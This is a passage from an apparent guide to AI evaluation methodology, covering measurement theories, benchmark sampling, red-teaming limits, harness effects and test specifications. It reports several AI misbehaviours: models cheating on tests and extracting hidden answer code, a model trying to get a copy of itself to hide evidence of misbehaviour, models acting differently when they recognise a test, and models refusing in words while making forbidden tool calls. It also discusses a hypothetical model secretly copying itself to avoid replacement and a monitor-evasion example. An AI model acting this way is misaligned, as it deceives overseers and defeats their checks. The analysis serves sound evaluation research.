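They object to other practices besides averaging. A review they cite covered 445 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half tried to measure something whose definition was contested or missing, and that fewer than one in six used a statistical test to support their comparisons. They also argue that red-teaming doesn't measure propensity, because it samples a few hostile contexts that people happened to think of.

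Item response theory, which psychologists developed for testing people, looks like a solution because it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

where θ is now the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is about 73%.

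In most AI evaluations, researchers estimate both numbers from the same table of successes and failures. A high *b* then means only that many systems failed the question. Two questions can have the same *b* but be hard for unrelated reasons, and knowing *b* doesn't help researchers write another equally hard question. The estimates can also shift when researchers add stronger systems, even though the capability of the existing systems has not changed. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the method works well when it is backed by a theory. In research on human memory, for instance, psychologists can predict which distractions will make a list harder to recall before anyone takes the test.

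Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, take a more permissive view. They want every evaluator to state a theory of capability, but they don't think that any one theory is strictly better than the others. They set out five:

- Classical test theory treats a score as true ability plus random error, so capability is simply average performance. Nearly all AI benchmarks assume this.
- Item response theory gives more credit for success on harder or more informative questions.
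- Cognitive diagnostic models describe a system by the skills it has mastered. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. The evaluator also has to decide whether a question requires all of its listed skills or any one of them.
- Bayesian network models let some skills depend on others.
- Response-time models also count how long an answer takes. For an AI system, delay often reflects hardware or network traffic, so Jo and Wilson suggest measuring the computation it spends instead.

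All five come from the study of people, and they usually treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson point out that AI systems make systematic errors that depend on wording, format, sampling settings and earlier conversation. They add a term for the effect of wording and assume that it averages to zero over all the natural ways of asking a question. That assumption isn't safe for an ordinary benchmark, which has only one wording per question, usually all written by the same few people.

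To show that the choice of theory matters, they ran seven open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each, and analysed the answers under four of the theories. Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because the sarcasm questions were easier. The two skill-based theories gave different results for social reasoning. When the analysis included world knowledge as a separate skill, the models' social reasoning scores rose markedly, because missing knowledge could now explain poor film recommendations.

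A reader who saw only one of these analyses could not tell that another was possible. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which the evaluator states what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have, and which sources of variation she averaged over or held fixed. Where feasible, she should also check whether her conclusions hold under another theory.

Some developers would reply that a benchmark is an engineering tool, valuable because it is quick and gives everyone the same number. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but argue that even a quick benchmark rests on an assumption about which variation is meaningful and which is noise, and that writing it down needn't slow anyone down. Others care only whether a score predicts failures in real use. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction is the ultimate goal, but say an explicit theory helps clarify what is being predicted. The second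 objection seems right for an evaluator with plenty of data from the actual deployment, since a theory of skills may add little to it. She needs a theory when she has to predict performance in situations her data doesn't cover.

### Tendencies that can be too strong or too weak

In these models, more capability never makes a task harder, but a stronger tendency can. Suppose a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A system that is too averse to risk takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. Only a system between these extremes takes the 50% chance of $30, which is the best choice on average.

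Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend item response theory to cover such cases. Each task gets an "ideal band" with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and the probability of success is

*P* = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, σ is the S-shaped function from the Rasch model, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success falls at the edges of the band. *A* scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle of the band. For the choice of gambles, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the default adjustment for the width of the band and a basic steepness of 1, a system at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 3 about 4% of the time. If the upper limit goes to infinity, too much of the tendency is never harmful,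 and the formula becomes an ordinary capability model.

They tested the model on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one doesn't know about). For each tendency, they wrote about 250 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough that lack of ability would not be an obstacle. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands, following written descriptions of seven levels from −3 to +3. Twelve models then answered the questions both without special instructions and under seven prompts, each of which pushed them towards a different level.

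In most cases the measured tendency closely followed the steering prompts, with a correlation of at least 0.9. But one model's measured extraversion barely tracked the prompts (0.12), and another responded erratically to prompts about risk. So the method can detect resistance to steering as well as a model's default position.

Knowing the tendencies also improved predictions slightly. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They used six existing benchmarks not designed around these traits. Adding tendencies to a list of 18 capability demands made no significant difference when the classifier had seen questions from the same benchmarks. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, the score rose by 0.019 on average, and ten of the twelve models showed a gain.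 Evaluators most need help with this second task, predicting results in cases unlike those they have tested.

This approach gives "tends to" a different meaning than the dispositional account does. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues locate a system on a trait from the tasks it gets wrong, so their space needs tasks with many different bands. Voudouris and colleagues ask how often a behaviour occurs as incentives change, which requires a space with the same request under many different incentives. An evaluator who reports that a model "tends to take risks" should say which of these she measured.

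### Unable to guarantee, or certain not to happen

The word "cannot" is ambiguous in a way that matters for safety. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) examines it using Coalition Logic, a formal system for reasoning about what groups of agents can bring about. In this logic, a group can ensure an outcome if its members have a joint action that produces the outcome whatever everyone else does. Wang defines inability as the negation of this, so his new symbol for inability adds nothing that Coalition Logic couldn't already express. He argues that inability deserves study in its own right because it follows patterns that are easy to miss.

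For an evaluator, the most important pattern is that a model may do something it is unable to ensure. Suppose a model tries to send a file out of a closed network through one of two ports. A monitor can watch only one port at a time, and the model and the monitor choose their ports at the same moment. The model is unable to ensure that the file gets out, because the monitor might be watching the port it picks. But the monitor is also unable to ensure that the file stays in, and the file gets out whenever the two choose different ports. "The model is unable to send the file" is true in Wang's sense, but it would be a very poor basis for an absence claim.

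To support that claim, the evaluator would have to show that no combination of actions by anyone involved leads to the file getting out. In Coalition Logic, this means that the group containing everyone cannot bring about that outcome.

Inability also carries over from larger groups to smaller ones. If a model and its user together can't ensure some result, the model can't ensure it alone. But a model that can't ensure a result alone might be able to with its user's help. Inability carries over from weaker goals to stronger ones, so a model that can't ensure that it reads a file can't ensure that it reads the file and sends it on.

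### The model that went from 30% to 85%

The accounts disagree about the model at the start of this section, and each would send the evaluator to look for different evidence.

| Account | What it says about the original model | What the evaluator needs to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis | It may well be able to solve the problems, but the 85% belongs to a different model | How often it tried, how it does with other prompts, and how much computation the fine-tuning took |
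| Voudouris and colleagues' dispositions | Neither score measures a capability | How success changes with the demands of the problems, before and after fine-tuning |
| Classical test theory, as Jo and Wilson describe it | Its capability on these problems, asked in this way, is 30% | Whether other wordings give the same average |
| Skill-based theories, also from Jo and Wilson | It may lack one skill that many of the problems need | Which skills each problem needs |
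| Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' ideal band | It may have too much or too little of some tendency | The band for each problem, and results under prompts that push the tendency up and down |
| Wang's inability | It can't guarantee a solution, and nor can the fine-tuned model | Who else is acting, and whether they could fine-tune it |

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, since they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and further training. The 85% is therefore only indirect evidence about the original model. It is good evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation compared with the original training, because the original model then probably already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to draw out, but they don't set a threshold. Whatever the amount, the evaluator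 should check that the training examples didn't include the test answers.

The 30% could also mean several things. Suppose there were 100 problems. If the model attempted 33 and solved 30, it succeeded on 91% of its attempts, and fine-tuning may mainly have taught it to attempt the rest. If it attempted all 100, the plain request gives no sign of a hidden ability, so she has to try other prompts. Or perhaps 55 of the problems required a file format the model didn't know, and it had every other skill they needed. Learning that format would raise its score from 30% to 85% without improving its programming.

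She should choose which of these questions to pursue based on the decision at hand. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, anyone with modest resources can repeat the fine-tuning, so a claim about misuse has to cover the tuned model. If customers can only send prompts, the tuned model matters mainly as a warning that better prompts might get far more than 30% out of the original. She should look for those prompts before saying what customers can't do with it.

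### Nobody yet knows which features matter

All of this assumes the evaluator knows which features of a context to vary. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody has a mature theory of this for AI systems. Researchers don't yet know what makes a mathematical problem hard for a language model, or which cues are most likely to make it deceive. The other accounts have the same gap. Harding and Sharadin's test needs a list of which changes are relevant to a task and which are not, but in translation, for example, almost any change to the text is relevant. Jo and Wilson's correction for wording needs a sample of all the natural ways to ask a question, which nobody can observe.

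Voudouris and colleagues reply that the missing theory is the central problem for the science of evaluation, not a defect in their framework. The people who built the first thermometers had mistaken ideas about heat, but they made progress because they stated those ideas clearly enough for others to correct. Evaluators could likewise take their first guesses from research on human memory, perception and personality, then revise them as results come in.

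This is a convincing research plan, but it is less useful to an evaluator who has to advise on a release next month. If she leaves out a feature that matters and her tests happen to hold it constant, her curve will look smooth and reliable, and she will have no warning that it fails when that feature changes. For example, an arithmetic curve from tests in English may not hold for the same sums in Thai.

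She can at least test her chosen features by checking whether they help predict results on tasks she didn't use to build the scale. The gain of 0.019 on unseen benchmarks suggests that the tendencies do help prediction, but only a little. A good result can show that the listed features are useful, but not that the list is complete.

Even a sensible feature is hard to measure consistently. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the ideal-band method to 28 tendencies, including altruism, conformity and the need for power. One language model wrote questions to fit particular bands, and another judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. Across 8,374 questions, the two bands matched exactly 30.5% of the time. In 83.2% of cases, both ends of the judged band were within one level of the target, a generous margin on a seven-level scale.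 This tested the scale itself, not any system's tendencies. An evaluator who used these bands to set the limits of her space should expect many of those limits to be off by a level.

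## Finding the unstated assumptions in an existing evaluation

Published evaluations rarely list the features the evaluators considered and how far they varied each one. A reader can reconstruct much of that list from the methods section, the prompts, the scoring code and any released logs.

### A procedure for reading an evaluation

1. Write down the claim, its form (existence, rate or absence), and the situations and behaviours that readers would take it to cover.
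2. For the inputs, the environment and the behaviour set in turn, ask what the evaluators held fixed, what they varied, and what their set-up could not have recorded.
3. Find the places where the claim goes further than the tests. For each one, write out the assumption that bridges the gap, in the form "the result would have been much the same if …".
4. Look for evidence for each assumption. If there is none, narrow the claim or run a test.

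Suppose a developer reports that a chat model refused 490 of 500 harmful requests, and concludes that it is safe to use as an office assistant with access to email and files. The methods section might give these answers to the questions in step 2:

| | Held fixed | Varied | Could not have been recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | English; one message per conversation; one wording per request | The kind of harm | The model's response to a user who keeps asking |
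| Environment | No tools or files; one system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) | Nothing | What the model does with an email it opens |
| Behaviour set | Each reply counts as a refusal or as compliance | Nothing | Actions through tools, including actions that accompany a refusal |

The developer's conclusion assumes that the model would have refused as often with tools, and as often when users asked again after a refusal. The 500 replies support neither assumption. The developer could avoid both by claiming only that the model refuses about 98% of such requests when it has no tools and the requests arrive as single English messages.

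If a report doesn't mention a setting, the evaluators probably left it at one value, so it belongs in the "held fixed" column. Someone checking an existence claim can skip most of the table and focus on whether the scoring was right.

An unstated assumption can be true, and most are harmless. Every test holds many things fixed, even the day of the week, so a hostile reader could use this procedure to attack any evaluation. The assumptions worth pursuing are about features that the claim leaves open and that are known to change what models do, such as wording, tools, harnesses and scoring rules.

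### Benchmark questions as a sample

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that the questions in a benchmark are in effect a sample from a much larger set that could have tested the same skill. What we can conclude about the skill from a score therefore depends on how the builders chose the sample.

Voudouris and colleagues cite Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these down with keywords, a language model and human judgement, and 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each remaining benchmark.

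Of the benchmarks, 12.3% use only questions from datasets that were easy to get, which statisticians call convenience sampling. Another 27.0% include some questions chosen that way. Only 17.1% include any questions drawn at random from a defined space of tasks, and 7.0% use random draws alone. Just over half (55.2%) include questions picked deliberately to cover a defined space. Deliberate choice can give a benchmark variety, but it doesn't supply the weights that a rate claim needs, because a kind of question that is common in the benchmark may be rare in use.

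Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators, so its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on AIME may therefore fail at the same problems with larger numbers, because language models find these difficult. People who reuse the exam as a benchmark inherit this restriction on the numbers, probably without noticing, but their claim about mathematical ability isn't limited to problems with small numbers.

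Convenience sampling also affects error bars, because a confidence interval calculated from a convenience sample doesn't apply to any defined population. Most of the benchmarks in the review had no uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Benchmarks also often hold fixed whether a model could have seen the questions before. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, has been public for years, so a score on it alone can't separate skill from memory. When other researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, which suggests that some of the original problems were in the training data.

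The review's percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. Still, random sampling would remain a minority practice unless the error were very large. Nearly half of the benchmarks (46.6%) came with no evidence that they measured what their builders said they did, so readers will often have to work out the assumptions themselves.

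### The red team's search

After a red-teaming exercise, an evaluator might report that skilled testers found no way to make the model do something harmful. Readers tend to conclude that users won't find one either, which assumes that the testers' search represents the searches of everyone who will ever use the model. The exercise fixed the number of testers, their skills, their languages and the weeks they had. It also fixed which harms they looked for, so threat coverage is a problem too.

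Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leads to a serious failure, and testers hold 5,000 conversations. If they search no better than ordinary users, they have a 95% chance of seeing no failures. A product that handles a million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. Companies hire red-teamers because they find failures more often than ordinary users do, but readers can't adjust for this unless the report estimates how much more often.

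The length of a conversation is easy to overlook. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an attack that built up gradually over several messages and worked against GPT-4 56% of the time, more often than earlier attacks. A later method succeeded more than 80% of the time on average within ten rounds, against models including GPT-4o. Red teamers who tested only single-message conversations could not have found either weakness, however many they tried.

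Red-teaming can also mislead when it succeeds. Obtaining a harmful answer doesn't show how often the model would give it, since the model may do so only under contrived provocation, as Voudouris and colleagues note.

### What a model says it would do

Many safety tests work like questionnaires. The evaluator describes a situation in a few sentences and asks the model to judge an action or choose what it would do. In one item from TrustLLM, a widely cited test of this kind, the model is a babysitter who can either keep the child safe and entertained or expose the child to something potentially lethal. Evaluators then add up the answers and draw conclusions about the model's safety or ethics.

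Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that this requires two assumptions. The first is that a model's answers indicate how it will behave inside a harness, the software that feeds the model its task, manages its memory and passes on its actions. The second is that the model will behave in the real situations as it does in the described ones. They focus on the harness, which they think other critics have neglected.

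They illustrate this with a hypothetical model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short text stating that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. An agent in the same position would receive messages from colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, some file listings, and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's update. Nobody would tell it that it faces a moral choice or offer it two options. It would have to notice the relevant facts, think of copying itself and carry this out over many steps, while the harness prompted it to plan and stored what it had learnt. The two cases therefore differ in the inputs, the available actions, the amount of feedback, and the processing between input and action. The questionnaire is informative only if none of these differences changes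 the outcome much.

The critique also draws on experiments. Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry out the same requests when they run as agents. In one study, standard training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Other evidence is less relevant. For example, a model with access to tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. This shows that tools change what a model can do, but it is weak evidence about whether the model's stated choices match its actions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open, which seems fair.

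Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compared words and actions directly. They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, a role in one of six regulated fields, such as finance, law or pharmaceuticals. Each model had four or five mock tools, and some of these opened sensitive records with planted personal details. In seven scenarios per field a user sought information that the model should not have retrieved, and in two more the request was legitimate. The researchers also varied three other things:

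- the system prompt, which was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged the use of tools;
- the request, which either named the tools or only described the goal;
- the oversight, which was absent, silent or able to block forbidden calls.

They ran every combination three times and analysed the 17,420 runs that remained after removing 76 with errors. They used fixed rules to determine whether a model had attempted a forbidden tool call, and searched for typical refusal phrases to determine whether its final message was a refusal.

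Even with the safety prompt, all six models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the safety prompt and 79.3% (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tools. An evaluator who kept only the final messages would have counted all 266 refusals as safe.

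The system prompt alone had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs with the safety prompt, 31% with the neutral prompt and 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use. An evaluation with a single system prompt, as in the office-assistant example, holds fixed a feature that changed this model's result by up to 57 percentage points.

The experiment counts any run without tool calls as safe, and Claude made none in 74% of its neutral runs. Across all neutral runs, the six models' safe rates ranged from 21% to 80%, but among runs with at least one tool call they all fell between 11% and 24%. Much of Claude's lead therefore came from using tools less often. The mock tools also returned everything without checking permissions, so the results measure attempts rather than damage.

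The order of events is also a problem, because a model might open a record, see what it contains and then refuse to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count that as a violation, since the query would already have gone through in a real system. This classification is right for a claim about accessing data, but less so for a claim about disclosing it.

This experiment doesn't directly test questionnaires, because the words and the actions came from the same run. But if a refusal is a poor guide to what the model is doing at that moment, an answer about an imaginary babysitter is unlikely to be a better guide to what it will do next month. The experiment also shows that checking can be cheap, since all the runs together cost about $120 in fees.

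Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that a good questionnaire may be a valid test of a model that people only chat with. For agents, they want evidence that the questionnaire can detect what it is supposed to detect. Researchers could give it to models deliberately trained to have a dangerous tendency and measure how often it detects that tendency across different harnesses and situations. If it misses most of these models, a good score is only weak evidence that a model lacks the tendency.

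### When the model recognises a test

Using test results to predict how a model will behave in deployment assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings, which may not be true if the model can tell them apart.

Suppose a model gives forbidden advice in 2% of conversations that it classifies as tests and in 20% of all others. If it classifies 90% of tests correctly, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. If it also classifies 5% of real conversations as tests, the rate in real use will be 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%. Running more tests would only make the estimate of the 3.8% more precise. Varying the topic, the wording or the user's apparent motives wouldn't help either if every version still looked like a test. Whether a conversation looks like a test is a feature of the context that the evaluator has unintentionally held nearly fixed.

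Whether a model believes it is being tested is also difficult to vary. Evaluators would have to remove every sign of a test, because a model needs to find only one. A questionnaire that sets out a moral dilemma in three tidy sentences is probably easy to recognise as a test, and so is a mock database that opens for anyone. Even if no signs remained, a cautious model could treat every situation as a test until it saw strong evidence otherwise.

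It is harder to check whether a test reveals a model's true propensities than whether it reveals its true capabilities. If evaluators suspect that a model is holding back on a programming test, they can train it on similar problems and see whether its score jumps. They can't check for honesty that way, because training a model to be dishonest would change the tendency they wanted to measure.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is thinking about the test. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI reported incidents including one in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

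METR found it somewhat reassuring that such behaviour was fairly overt, because this suggests OpenAI would also have noticed anything worse. METR would worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, since it might have learnt to hide them. A clean result is weak evidence of safety if a model that hides its faults would also produce one. METR says tests before release can't settle the matter alone, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. One partial check is to compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work, which is how OpenAI found some of the incidents.

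### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games using two harnesses. The foundation's September 2026 report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gave two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

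The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

The harness also changed how much Astra's score depended on reasoning effort, a setting that lets users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, the same change raised it from 98.0% to 98.6%. (The 99.9% came from "high", an intermediate setting.) Someone who tested with only the Standard harness might have reported that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to solve these games,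 which is true only when the model keeps losing its earlier thoughts.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier on the benchmark's public games. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at that time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

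ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Both are legitimate, though identical conditions may favour some models over others. Harding and Sharadin would give each model the set-up that suits it best. A customer who buys OpenAI's own product will probably learn more from the Provider Adapter score, while someone who plans to build her own simple harness should look at the Standard score.

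Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site had printed the comparison itself. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but 37 percentage points of the apparent gain came from changing the harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

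### Tests that were not closed

Evaluators who study hacking usually run a model in an isolated network and assume that nothing it does there can affect anyone outside. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this assumption had failed and that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company blamed a "configuration error" that had left the models with access to the open internet, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (bne IntelliNews, 2026). *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the second major laboratory to disclose such a failure that month.

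The evaluators believed they had fixed the environment as a closed network, but it included the internet and everyone on it. A write-up of those tests would have described the wrong possibility space, however carefully the evaluators chose the tasks and scored the answers. The mistake also changed what the recorded actions meant, because breaking into a company's server, unlike breaking into a practice server, harms people.

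*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company found the three incidents in a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs. Dividing three by 141,000 would not show how often the models do this when they can. For that, we would need to know how many of the runs had an internet connection and gave the model a reason to use it. The tested system also differed from the released product. Anthropic says the models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse.

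The review of transcripts began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and identified all three incidents the next day. The evidence was already in the logs and was quick to find once people looked. An evaluator therefore needs to ask both whether the set-up could have recorded an event and whether anyone checked the records.

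### What counts as a pass or a fail

Scoring every run as a pass or a fail puts very different behaviours into the same category. In its 2024 guidelines, METR separates "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if it is easy to fix and has little to do with ability, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, the sandbox is more restrictive than intended, or the model refuses on ethical grounds. It is real if there is no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons incorrectly about a tricky technical concept. If evaluators count both as "fail" and report that the model can't do the task, they are assuming that none of the failures were spurious.

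In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to read every run that got less than the best score and explain what went wrong. It also lists warning signs that an outside reader can look for. One is a low success rate on easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation. Another is wild variation between runs on the same task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess earns a high score. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses and had not confirmed by experiment that failures divide this neatly.

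Passes need just as much attention, as METR found when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it from a suite of software tasks of varying length. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

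METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Rule for runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is nearly seven full-time working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* works out.

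The rule for scoring cheats can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a task that takes a person 20 hours, with three honest solutions, five cheats and two failures. If the cheats count as failures, the success rate is 30%, and the horizon is probably below 20 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 80%, and if the evaluators exclude them, it is 60% (three of five). Either of those rates puts the horizon above 20 hours.

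Each rule for scoring tasks on which the model cheated relies on a different assumption about what it would have done otherwise. Counting those tasks as failures implies that it would have failed all of them, although it may have cheated on some that it could have solved honestly. Counting them as successes implies that it would have solved all of them, unless the claim is only that it can get a passing score by any means. Leaving them out implies that it would have solved them about as often as similar tasks on which it didn't cheat, which isn't a safe assumption if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

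METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The usual rule depends heavily on how well METR detects cheating, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond what the suite can measure. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

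METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities. Checking that claim therefore means examining those scores and the trend, since the time horizon doesn't support it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

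An evaluator's choice of what to record can matter as much as how she scores it. In the experiment on text refusals and tool calls, one version of the oversight software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from whatever the tools returned. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data in its reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. But the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the experiment could have missed a change smaller than 10 to 13 points. The log of attempts shows that the reduction in leaks came from the software, so it would disappear in any product that lacked the software. An evaluator who recorded only leaks might instead conclude that the models had become more careful.

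### Assumptions, warning signs and repairs

| Method | Unstated assumption | Sign that it has failed | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | The questions represent a wider population | Scores drop on new or reworded questions | Define the population first, then sample from it at random |
| Red teaming | The testers' search can stand in for every later user's | Users soon find failures that the testers missed | Limit the claim to attackers with a stated level of skill, time and access |
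| Questionnaire | Stated choices predict actions | It misses models with a known dangerous tendency | Check it against such models, or test agents in realistic settings |
| Test of text refusals | A model that refuses in words does not act | Forbidden tool calls accompany refusals | Record and score tool calls as well as text |
| Any test of propensity | The model behaves the same way in tests and in use | Its reasoning mentions the test, or records of real use look different | Vary the signs of a test, and compare results with monitored use |
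| Agent benchmark | The score belongs to the model and not to the harness | The score changes sharply under another harness | Name the harness beside the score, and use the one that fits the claim |
| Test in an isolated network | Nothing outside can be reached | Logs show contact with outside systems | Check the isolation before the test, and monitor it during every run |
| Automatic pass-or-fail scoring | Every pass shows the skill, and every fail shows a lack of it | Cheating, crashes or refusals among the scored runs | Read the runs, record these outcomes separately, and report the result under each scoring rule |

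## Writing the specification

Once an evaluator knows what she wants to claim, she can write the specification. It sets out the declared space, meaning the situations and behaviours the claim covers, along with the claim, the subject, the weights and the period for which the claim should hold. She writes it before testing because, after seeing the results, she could narrow the space to leave out the failures.

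Suppose an online shop uses a customer-service agent, a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Total refunds on any one order must not exceed $200 unless a manager approves. The shop wants to know whether the agent keeps to this limit.

### Tasks as functions of their parameters

Burden writes an instance of a task as μ = *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), where *M* is the task and the *x*s are the features that can vary. For the refund task, *x*₁ could be the amount the customer wants, *x*₂ could be whether a manager has approved it, and μ would be one conversation.

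Burden assumes that each set of feature values gives exactly one instance, and that no other set gives the same one. This is mainly to keep the notation simple, but evaluators can also use the assumption to check a draft. If two different instances have the same values, the list of features is incomplete. For example, two customers might each ask for a $150 refund without approval, but the second received $150 on the same order yesterday. The agent may pay the first customer and not the second, so the draft needs a feature for earlier refunds.

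No list could pass this test literally, because two conversations nearly always differ by at least a few words. An evaluator can instead treat each combination of values as a cell that contains many conversations, and keep splitting cells until the remaining differences shouldn't affect the result. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a "uniformity hypothesis" as the criterion for when to stop splitting. In software testing, this term generally means an assumption that all the cases in a cell behave alike.

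In Burden's notation, a system's response can consist of several numbers, such as a performance score and a safety score. An evaluation of the refund agent needs both, because an agent that turned down every request would never exceed the limit but would also deny valid refunds.

### Operational design domains

Engineers who work on automated driving already write documents of this kind. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a vehicle should be able to drive itself, such as on motorways in clear weather. ISO (2023) published requirements for describing these conditions in a hierarchy, mainly for vehicles that drive themselves only in some conditions. Vehicles at level 5, the highest level of automation, have an unlimited ODD, according to the scope text in BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. Similarly, a developer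 who calls a chatbot safe without naming a use is in effect claiming that it is safe in every use.

Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) proposed extending ODDs to AI systems in general. The security company Trail of Bits first published the paper on 7 March 2023, and the models it discusses include GPT-3 and Bard. It appeared on a preprint server in June 2026.

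Khlaaf argues that a general model has too many applications for anyone to assess its risks as a whole, so she wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular design against specific requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Within each use, assessors would consider combinations of four other categories: the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and the organisation's assets. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data under-represent some groups.

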